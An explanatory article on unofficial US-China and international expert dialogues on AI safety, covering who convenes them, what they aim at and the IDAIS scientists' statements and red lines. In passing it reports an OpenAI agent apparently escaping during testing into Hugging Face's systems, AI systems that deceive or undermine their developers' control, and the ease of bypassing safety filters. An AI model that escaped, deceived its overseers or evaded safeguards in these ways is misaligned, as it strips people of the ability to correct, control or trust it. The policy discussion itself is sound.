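# International scientific dialogue on AI safety between the United States, China and other states

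## What expert dialogues on AI risk are and what they are for

Expert dialogues on AI risk are unofficial meetings in which scientists, former officials and policy specialists from several countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments and companies could do about them. The best known bring together Americans and Chinese, often with Europeans and Canadians. One series has run since 2019. By 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counted twelve dialogues between China and Western countries, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*.

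The participants in these meetings sign no treaties and run no agencies, and officials are free to ignore anything the participants agree on. The meetings can therefore be useful only indirectly, through what officials later read, hear or borrow from them.

### Three tracks

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. In September 2026, for example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade negotiations that also covered AI. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

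Track II talks are unofficial talks between people who do not speak for their governments, such as scientists, scholars and former officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing jointly run a Track II series on AI in national security, which began in 2019.

Track 1.5 sits between the two and mixes serving officials, usually in a private capacity, with outside experts. Henry Kissinger's discussions of AI risk with Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2023 come close to this format. Kissinger had held no office for decades and Xi was a serving head of state, but Xi was not taking part in a private capacity. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) classifies the same discussions as Track II, so the boundaries between the tracks are loose in practice.

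### Why the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, cited 2022 figures showing that 28 percent of the world's top AI researchers came from the United States and 26 percent from China. They also judged that most Chinese language models still lagged well behind. Two years later that judgement no longer held. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and the gap turned out to be small. A safety rule that bound only one of the two countries would therefore miss a large share of frontier models.

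The same closeness also adds to the distrust. The two countries are military rivals, and both governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. In November 2026 Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

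Chips are another grievance. Since 2020 the US government has used export controls, which are limits on selling technology abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Siddiqui and colleagues count four expansions of these controls under President Biden alone. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days later. In September Xiao had asked both governments to avoid any such new restrictions just before their talks on AI.

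The United States and China also disagree over copying. A developer can "distil" a strong model by training a weaker one on its answers, which is far cheaper than building a strong model from scratch. After Kimi K3 appeared, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had done this to American models. Bessent suggested sanctions, and China's commerce ministry responded by complaining of double standards and "AI hegemonism". A Chinese government database, meanwhile, listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba then barred its staff from using Claude.

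### Dangers that cross borders

Three kinds of danger come up again and again in the dialogues.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Non-state actors such as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations cause the most worry, because neither the United States nor China can deter them as it deters the other. Scientists who met in London in April 2026 warned that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill could within a year have some of the cyberattack methods that states have, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

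Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The system need not be malicious. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that a badly specified goal could lead to loss of control if the system was powerful and the goal implied keeping the system running.

Accidental military escalation begins when an AI system gives a false warning, misidentifies a target or launches a cyber operation nobody ordered, and the other country takes it for an attack. Xiao points out that governments that distrust each other would have little time and little information to tell the accident from a real attack.

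All of these risks can cross borders. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so a gang in a third country could use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital. Help can also cross borders. Xiao recounts a case in which an AI agent from the American company OpenAI reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

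Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. The report adds a broader category of "systemic" risks, in which Xiao includes unemployment and harm to children. These two problems matter to both societies, but they don't give rivals the same reason to talk as the other dangers, where one country's failure can directly injure the other.

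Advocates of dialogue often cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent unintended nuclear detonations while still aiming missiles at each other. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, concludes from this example in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks depend on mutual interest and don't require mutual trust. Governments have a similar motive to cooperate on AI but, as Edelman concedes, weaker means of doing so, because they owned the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI.

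### The aims, and how each should work

Supporters of expert dialogues tend to be vague about what the meetings achieve. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and has recommended funding for such meetings, complains in *Theories of change for track II diplomacy* that phrases like "building trust" and "finding common ground" rarely come with an explanation of the mechanism. The dialogues have quite different aims, and a meeting can serve one while failing at the rest.

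The most basic purpose of these dialogues is a shared understanding of the risks. Specialists on each side explain which risks worry them and what evidence they have, then brief people at home who would otherwise be guessing. Wasil and Durgin found scientists in both countries already warning in public about AI systems that deceive people or escape control, but they searched for such statements, so their collection does not show how common the view is. Siddiqui and colleagues reviewed 44 government and company documents more systematically and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which a Chinese participant could take as a reason to say less.

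A common vocabulary matters because two delegations could endorse "AI safety" and mean quite different things. The Chinese term *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese standard on AI *anquan* that covers both models able to copy themselves and text that incites people against the socialist system. The official announcements of September 2026 also used different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". Yet the White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The mismatch did no harm because everybody knew what both texts referred to. A mismatch over "autonomous weapon"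 would be worse. That term is in the glossary that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have been writing, which is described in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

Unofficial talks also let people test ideas that governments can disown. Suppose an American official wonders whether China would accept a ban on AI-enabled cyberattacks against hospitals. Asking formally would reveal a position and risk a public refusal. A retired official can suggest the same idea as a personal thought, watch the reaction and report back. If it goes badly, the government can say it never proposed anything. Edelman calls this "total deniability" and adds that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies. But if either government can disown an idea, the person across the table cannot know whether anyone in power supports it.

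Personal contacts matter most when something has gone wrong. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. An engineer who already knows a counterpart abroad might learn within an hour that alarming behaviour was a malfunction, and tell officials. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, make the related argument that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis happens. This is the hardest of the dialogues' aims to check, because a call that calmed somebody down would probably never become public.

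Joint recommendations work through the reputation of the scientists who sign them. When leading scientists from both countries sign the same text, officials in each country cannot easily dismiss it as foreign propaganda, because their own experts have endorsed it. The main example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior scientists. Some of their requests are specific enough to check. In 2023 the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out a later proposal, which would require developers to show their national authorities that a system will not cross agreed red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities no AI system should ever have. IDAIS has also called for "coordinated global action", which is too vague for anyone to comply with.

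The last aim is to prepare the ground for official agreements. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, calls the official AI talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Experts can find out beforehand where the agendas overlap. Tsinghua researchers did some of this publicly after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open those talks. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Wang expected more from subjects such as crime and terrorism than from defence. Another Chinese commentary, at China-US Focus, argues that official talks tend to stall on sanctions, so it recommends fuller use of Track II. This is a fair argument for moving the discussion elsewhere, but officials will still have to deal with the sanctions when they resume it.

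### What would count as success

A meeting does not achieve any of this just by taking place and ending politely. Hass, after seven years of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says progress is "very jagged", with meetings that seem to go nowhere and then a sudden jump. The tests below are therefore best applied over years, because a single round will rarely pass or fail them.

| Aim | What would count as success | What people may mistake for it |
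|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of risks | Documents written for audiences at home describe the same danger in both countries | Warm remarks after a meeting |
| Common vocabulary | Negotiators use an expert definition without reopening it | A glossary that only its authors use |
| Testing ideas | An idea enters an official position, or a government drops it after learning cheaply that the other side would refuse | A long list of proposals |
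| Contacts for a crisis | In a real incident or a rehearsal, the right people reach each other in time and believe what they hear | A full address book |
| Joint recommendations | A government or developer adopts the measure and outsiders can check that it did | Famous signatures |
| Groundwork for agreements | Officials arrive with one agenda and adopt terms that experts had worked out | An announcement of further talks |

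### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- **2019:** Brookings and Tsinghua begin their Track II dialogue on AI and national security.
- **October 2023:** Scientists from China, North America and Europe hold the first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford.
- **November 2023:** The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain.
- **November 2023:** Biden and Xi, meeting in San Francisco, agree to open official talks on AI.
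- **May 2024:** US and Chinese officials hold those talks in Geneva, once.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- **3 February 2026:** An international group of scientists publishes the second International AI Safety Report.
- **17–19 April 2026:** The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, warns of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.
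- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing, agree to resume official talks on AI.
- **25 September 2026:** The White House announces a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI.

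## Who convenes the dialogues and who takes part

Most expert dialogues on AI have one non-governmental convenor on each side, usually a Western think tank or charity and a Chinese university centre. Concordia AI compiled the database that comes closest to a register of these meetings.

### What the count of twelve includes

Jay Kimmel, the former US diplomat who reported Concordia's figure of twelve in ChinaTalk, did not name the dialogues. An earlier count has clearer criteria. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI and included both Chinese and Western participants. Only two dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI. Concordia estimated that the United States and China alone had more than forty unofficial dialogues on all subjects.

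The count rose from eight to twelve in about two years, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of dialogue. Kimmel writes only of "Track IIs", while the 2024 count included Track 1.5. Some well-known channels would probably not meet the 2024 criteria, because AI is just one item on their agenda or because they are research networks with members from around the world.

Six channels that were active in 2025 or 2026 show the range.

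| Channel | Convenors | Begun | Who takes part | Subject | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Brookings Institution; Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | 2019 | Scholars and former officials | AI in national security | Glossary, interim report |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Safe AI Forum, with Chinese research institutes as partners | 2023 | Mostly senior scientists | Extreme risks from frontier AI | Signed statements |
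| Track II on the digital economy | National Committee on US-China Relations; China-US Green Fund | Before 2024; eighth round in October 2025 | Former officials, academics, business people | Chips, AI, wireless networks | Joint recommendations and delegation lists |
| China-US Track 1.5 | International Department of the Chinese Communist Party; Asia Society | 2023; third round in August 2026 | Serving Chinese officials, business people, scholars | The whole relationship, including AI | Mainly speeches, through the press |
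| China-Europe Track II | CISS; Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | 2024 | Chinese and European experts | AI and international security | Summary of four rounds |
| AIR Net | Alliance of International Science Organizations | 2025 | Academic researchers, most of them in China | AI development, safety and governance | Joint statement |

CISS's partner in the *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation that specialises in private mediation.

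In May 2024, around the time US and Chinese officials met in Geneva, retired officers and former officials from the two countries met in Thailand to discuss military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a dialogue series that began covering AI in about 2018, but does not name its convenors. A dialogue like this could easily be missing from a count that relies on public information.

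Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, said in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the organization sits on national standards committees, advises government bodies and helps Chinese AI developers write safety frameworks. It also holds forums at large AI conferences in China and Singapore. The Safe AI Forum has a narrower role. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it to support IDAIS, and its work has since expanded slightly. In March 2026, its researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in China Focus's annual essay contest.

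### Invitations, money and ground rules

Convenors choose the participants, and nobody can apply for a seat. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a manual for organisers written in the month of the first IDAIS meeting, gives the fullest account of how to choose them. It recommends inviting people who want to work with others on safety and will keep to the rules of the meeting. For the kind of dialogue it focuses on, it also recommends that most participants have a technical background.

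That is sensible advice for avoiding arguments at a three-day meeting, but it also brings together people who already believe in cooperation. Kimmel's small poll hints at the effect. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of productive talks, while the Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every one. Kimmel found his respondents mostly through his own contacts, so the poll is weak evidence, but the gap is what one would expect if convenors select for goodwill.

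The digital economy track works through delegations. Its 2025 meeting in Beijing had sixteen Chinese members, led by Xu Lin, chairman of the China-US Green Fund, and eight Americans, led by Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists all the members.

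Private foundations pay for much of the Western side of this work. China Focus names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, and lists the grant-maker Open Philanthropy among the donors to Track II research in general. The Berggruen Institute also co-hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice, where its president signed the scientists' statement. The Safe AI Forum says it accepts no funding from corporate AI labs.

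Guest and colleagues want non-partisan funding so that neither country suspects the meeting of serving the other's interests. Private funding also can't be cancelled by a ministry when relations worsen, but it gives a few foundations a large say in which conversations happen.

The dialogues usually follow some version of the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The digital economy meetings are off the record, although the group publishes its members' names and its recommendations. Brookings describes its meetings with Tsinghua as deliberately discreet, partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The Americans who went to Thailand asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the meeting was over, and one spoke only anonymously.

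Guest and colleagues point out that keeping participants' names secret lets some people attend who otherwise could not, but may lead outsiders to take the meeting less seriously. They suggest announcing only some of the names. They also advise a rule against sharing technical specifics, since discussing how models fail can lead to discussing how to build better ones.

### What each group brings

Academic scientists dominate IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Such scientists can judge whether a claimed danger is real, and officials in Washington and Beijing know their names, but few of them have had to negotiate with a hostile government. Kimmel advises the AI safety community to refine its message for policymakers who have sat through years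 of fractious talks with China.

Former diplomats and officers have the opposite profile. Someone who has had to field military AI systems will think about accident investigations sooner than a computer scientist would. The group that met in Thailand had earlier run an exercise with two invented countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", in which one country's AI-guided weapon killed a pilot from the other. The algorithm had made a mistake, but the players quickly saw that nobody would believe this in a tense period. So they turned to more practical questions, such as who investigates after an accident and how the other country can know that the weapon will stay out of service until it is fixed. The participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

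Company staff know the most about current models and come the least, a problem that many of the convenors admit.

Serving officials sometimes attend as observers without taking part, which lets them listen without anyone treating their silence as consent. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, report that Brookings and CISS invited official observers and sent summaries to government departments.

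Officials speak at the Track 1.5 meetings, at least on the Chinese side. Chinese government agencies and local authorities took part in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Liu Haixing, the minister who heads the Communist Party's International Department, called for an end to zero-sum thinking. The Americans quoted in China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026) were business figures and Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon. None of them held government office. Cox made the article's only concrete point about AI, that it should not harm children. The format brings in a Chinese minister but seems to produce very little on AI.

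### Close to the state, far from the state

Chinese participants tend to have closer ties to their government than American participants do. Fu Ying, who has attended several IDAIS meetings, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who also attends regularly, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Guest and colleagues describe the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose leaders have signed IDAIS statements, as a quasi-government body with state funding that also builds advanced models.

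These ties restrict what people can say. A Chinese professor who criticised national policy in front of Americans would take a risk that an American professor would not. Listeners also cannot easily tell a personal opinion from an official line. China Focus reports that this doubt affects which joint projects Western researchers consider feasible.

The same ties make the Chinese participants worth talking to. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, notes that the views of such experts are not government policy but do help shape the debate at home. Tse adds that technologists and policymakers mix easily in Chinese cities, whereas he sees a wide gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. The anonymous American at the Thailand talks assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence,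 and welcomed it. "We actually want to impart information," the American said, and a report through intelligence channels would arrive faster.

Guest and colleagues cite a precedent in the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They note that there, too, the Soviet scientists were closer to their government than the Western scientists were to theirs.

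American participants can speak more freely but have less influence. According to China Focus, the researchers who attend Track II dialogues and the specialists who brief Congress on AI strategy belong to largely separate professional circles. Former officials are the main link between them. The Americans bound for Thailand met Pentagon staff beforehand and planned to report back afterwards. The anonymous participant described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer".

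Dialogues that rely on participants' ties to former colleagues in government lose access when those colleagues leave office. Colin Kahl, who presented the Brookings-Tsinghua work at a Brookings (2025) event ten days before Trump's inauguration, had been under secretary of defence for policy under Biden. That background helped him reach officials in the Biden administration but probably helps less under Trump. Taking part can also damage a career. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants as consorting with an adversary or running a private foreign policy.

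### What other countries add

Third countries' most practical contribution is a place to meet. The digital economy group asked the United States to ease visa rules for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors who want to attend conferences, which suggests that some of them struggle to get there. A meeting in Singapore or Switzerland avoids that problem, and Guest and colleagues recommend both countries because of their fairly good relations with the United States and China. IDAIS has met in Britain twice and in Italy once, as well as in Beijing and Shanghai.

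Participants from other countries also change the discussion, because when only Americans and Chinese take part, every concession looks like a loss for one side. A Canadian such as Bengio can press both sides on the same point without seeming to speak for either. Guest and colleagues also expect mixed groups to look less suspicious to critics at home. The digital economy group is strictly bilateral, but it apparently saw the value of including other countries, because it recommended inviting Britain, Canada and Singapore to discussions of extreme AI risks.

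Small states can sometimes take part more freely than the United States and China. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator and the head of the country's AI safety institute both signed the Venice statement. A serving American or Chinese official probably would not sign the same text, because people would read the signature as a change of policy. The Singapore government also hosted a conference in April 2025 at which scientists from rival countries agreed on research priorities.

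Britain and China opened a formal AI dialogue in 2025, which gave China another official channel to a Western government when its American one had stalled. AI Safety in China described the dialogue as a possible way for China to learn about the West. Britain published no account of the meeting, so outsiders cannot confirm that frontier safety was on the agenda. China can learn about American intentions only second-hand through this channel.

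### The complaint that the circle is too small

Critics say that the same few people attend all the dialogues, while developing countries and the companies that build frontier AI are largely absent. Concordia, which is itself involved in the dialogues, found in 2024 that participants were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, people from companies, or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. A month later, the Center for Data Innovation's *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (2024) called for more direct collaboration between American and Chinese experts.

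IDAIS has a stable core of participants with considerable turnover around it, so the criticism that the same few people take part is partly right. The published lists for the first three IDAIS statements contain 47 names. Eleven people, including two from the Safe AI Forum, signed all three statements, nine signed two, and 27 signed only one.

The dialogues share some participants. Xiao Qian of CISS represents the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in public and was also part of the digital economy delegation. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed all three IDAIS statements and co-chairs AIR Net, where Xue Lan is on the advisory board. The organisers Heide and Tse both spent time at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group founded in Oxford.

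Guest and colleagues defend inviting some of the same people repeatedly. They argue that new participants increase the number of people who know each other across countries, while repeated meetings between the same people build stronger relationships, and they let each organiser decide the balance. The case for repetition is convincing for a military dialogue, where participants take years to become candid. But relying on a small group is risky, because if two or three of the Chinese regulars fell out of favour, several dialogues would suffer at once.

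The critics are right about developing countries, unless China counts as one, as Beijing maintains. None of the 47 IDAIS signatories is listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers.

AIR Net belongs to a science alliance for the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, but 22 of the 30 expert members named in its paper *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. The list also includes people from Brazil, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and gives Brazil and Kenya as the countries of origin of two others.

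The convenors reply that the United States and China build the most powerful systems and are the least likely to cooperate unprompted, so a dialogue should start with them. That is surely correct for accidents between two militaries. The argument is weaker for IDAIS, whose signatories want red lines that would apply everywhere, including in countries that had no part in drawing them.

The shortage of company participants is the most damaging gap. None of the 24 delegates at the 2025 digital economy meeting worked for a frontier AI developer. Only four of the 47 people on the IDAIS lists did, two at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, one at ByteDance and one at Anthropic. Guest and colleagues suggest that companies may keep their staff away for fear of leaking technical know-how to competitors.

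The digital economy group recommended bringing AI companies into the dialogues. It also recommended a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control, made up of leading labs and safety experts and protected from disputes between the two governments. If a model escaped its operators' control, engineers at those labs would be the first to know, but few of them have met anyone from the other country whom they could call.

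## How scientists reach a joint statement: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Between October 2023 and April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) held five meetings, and each produced a joint statement. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang founded the series and called the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum has organised every meeting since. The forum started as a project of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

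The discussions are private, but the organisers and their hosts have published short accounts of them. These accounts and the statements show most of what happens between the invitation and the signed text.

### The steps of a meeting

Each meeting has local partners and a theme. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the second meeting and the Berggruen Institute the third. The partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting. A meeting's theme sometimes follows from an earlier meeting. The Venice meeting, for example, was about how to enforce the red lines agreed in Beijing six months earlier, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

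The dates suggest that the organisers schedule meetings and statements with official events in mind. The first group met on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, but published its statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI summit opened. The Shanghai meeting ended the day before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, where the Chinese premier spoke. To prepare for the London meeting, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Beijing a month beforehand to see Yao and other experts, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

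The discussions last two to four days. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day presenting their research agendas and comparing possible forms of regulation. The Venice sessions covered early-warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

Less is known about the drafting. The Beijing group had a statement by the end of its first day and presented it to officials on the second. That is fast for a text with five prohibitions and a plan for enforcing them, so someone probably brought a draft. The London group took three days to draft and sign its statement.

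The drafters apparently work in English. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) labels the English version of the Venice statement as the original and the Chinese as the official translation, and the London statement has the same labels. The translations are not always exact. The English version of the London statement puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which looks like a slip with Chinese numerals. A difference in the Oxford statement matters more. In the English version, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines, while in the Chinese they must do so to obtain the regulator's approval, which sounds much more like a licence.

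Participants are free not to sign. Tsinghua AIR reported at the time that more than twenty people came to Ditchley Park and only some of them signed. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists nineteen signatories. Most signatories give their employer, but a few give only their name. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, does this every time, and Karine Perset, who works on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, did it in 2023. Leaving out the employer presumably makes it easier to sign a text that one's institution has not approved.

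Finally, the scientists take the statement to political and business leaders. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but this is an organiser's description and does not commit the officials to anything. In Venice, policymakers and former leaders joined the scientists on the second day. Two of these guests, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the statement. After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists again briefed senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

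The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings name no serving American official. IDAIS has met twice in China and never in the United States, so the Chinese government has had much easier access to the scientists than the American government has.

### Oxford, 2023: a broad warning

The first statement warned that criminals and terrorists could misuse AI, and that developers' safety filters were easy to bypass. It also warned that future systems might escape human control altogether and that AI may threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades".

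The signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits. Developers were to share their risk assessments with the authorities and spend a third of their research budgets on safety. The statement proposed red lines without listing any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

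### Beijing, March 2024: the red lines

Five months later, the group drew the lines. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed for the first time, as did Fu Ying, Xue Lan and the head of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve this and help with it.
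- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

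Enforcing the other four rules depends on the rule on deception, because regulators cannot rely on tests that a model can fool. The statement puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, which they could do through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

Governments would register large models and training runs and adopt matching rules. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. This penalty was the harshest measure in any of the statements, and it would require the United States and China to accept an auditor that neither controlled.

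### Venice, September 2024: the institutions

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) added detail on enforcement. It asked governments to treat cooperation on safety as separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities, and proposed an international body where national safety authorities would meet. Every member country would adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires" that trigger action.

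Developers would have to submit a "safety case" for any model above a threshold. This is a quantitative argument, like those used in other safety-critical engineering, that should convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Governments could forbid further training until independent experts had approved it. The statement also called for research on verification, so that countries could eventually check each other's claims, perhaps with mechanisms built into AI chips.

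The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Robinson and Anthropic's Sam Bowman. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed after taking part remotely.

### Shanghai, July 2025: deception

The fourth statement said that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and gave examples. The *Special Edition* (2025) of Concordia AI's newsletter notes that much of the statement repeats earlier ones, but that the earlier statements placed most of the risks in the future.

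The scientists again asked governments to require safety assurances from developers, through evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. They wanted an international body to help set global red lines that outsiders could verify. Their main request to researchers was to build systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safety at the end.

The organisers' list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names 32 people, eleven of whom had signed none of the first three statements. The newcomers included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. Two others, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which evaluates AI systems, drafts standards and advises the government.

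### London, April 2026: attacks by non-state actors

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society, dealt with misuse. The statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, warns that AI is making attacks easier for terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, and making the worst attacks worse. Cyberattacks are its immediate concern, followed by biological attacks. The signatories included all four founders.

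The statement is much more practical than its predecessors. It calls on governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to build their own capacity to test what frontier models can do in cyberattacks and biology. It also recommends that governments and developers agree on legally binding thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, delay. It places special emphasis on delaying open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

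Developers would check the identity of users of their most dangerous models and give trusted defenders early access, so that the defenders could fix weaknesses first. For open-weight models, developers should remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Governments should require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their orders.

| Demand | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
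|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Define them; shut down any system that crosses one | Five lines | Early-warning thresholds before the lines | Global lines that outsiders can verify | None; thresholds for cyber capability |
| Evidence of safety | Developers satisfy regulators, even during training | Tests, guarantees or proofs | Safety cases and independent audits | Evaluations and monitoring | Tests before release, delay where needed |
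| Safety research | A third of developers' AI research budgets; at least the same share from governments | A third from developers and government funders | Global funds growing to a "significant fraction" of AI research spending | Systems that are safe by design | Sustained public funding, no figure |
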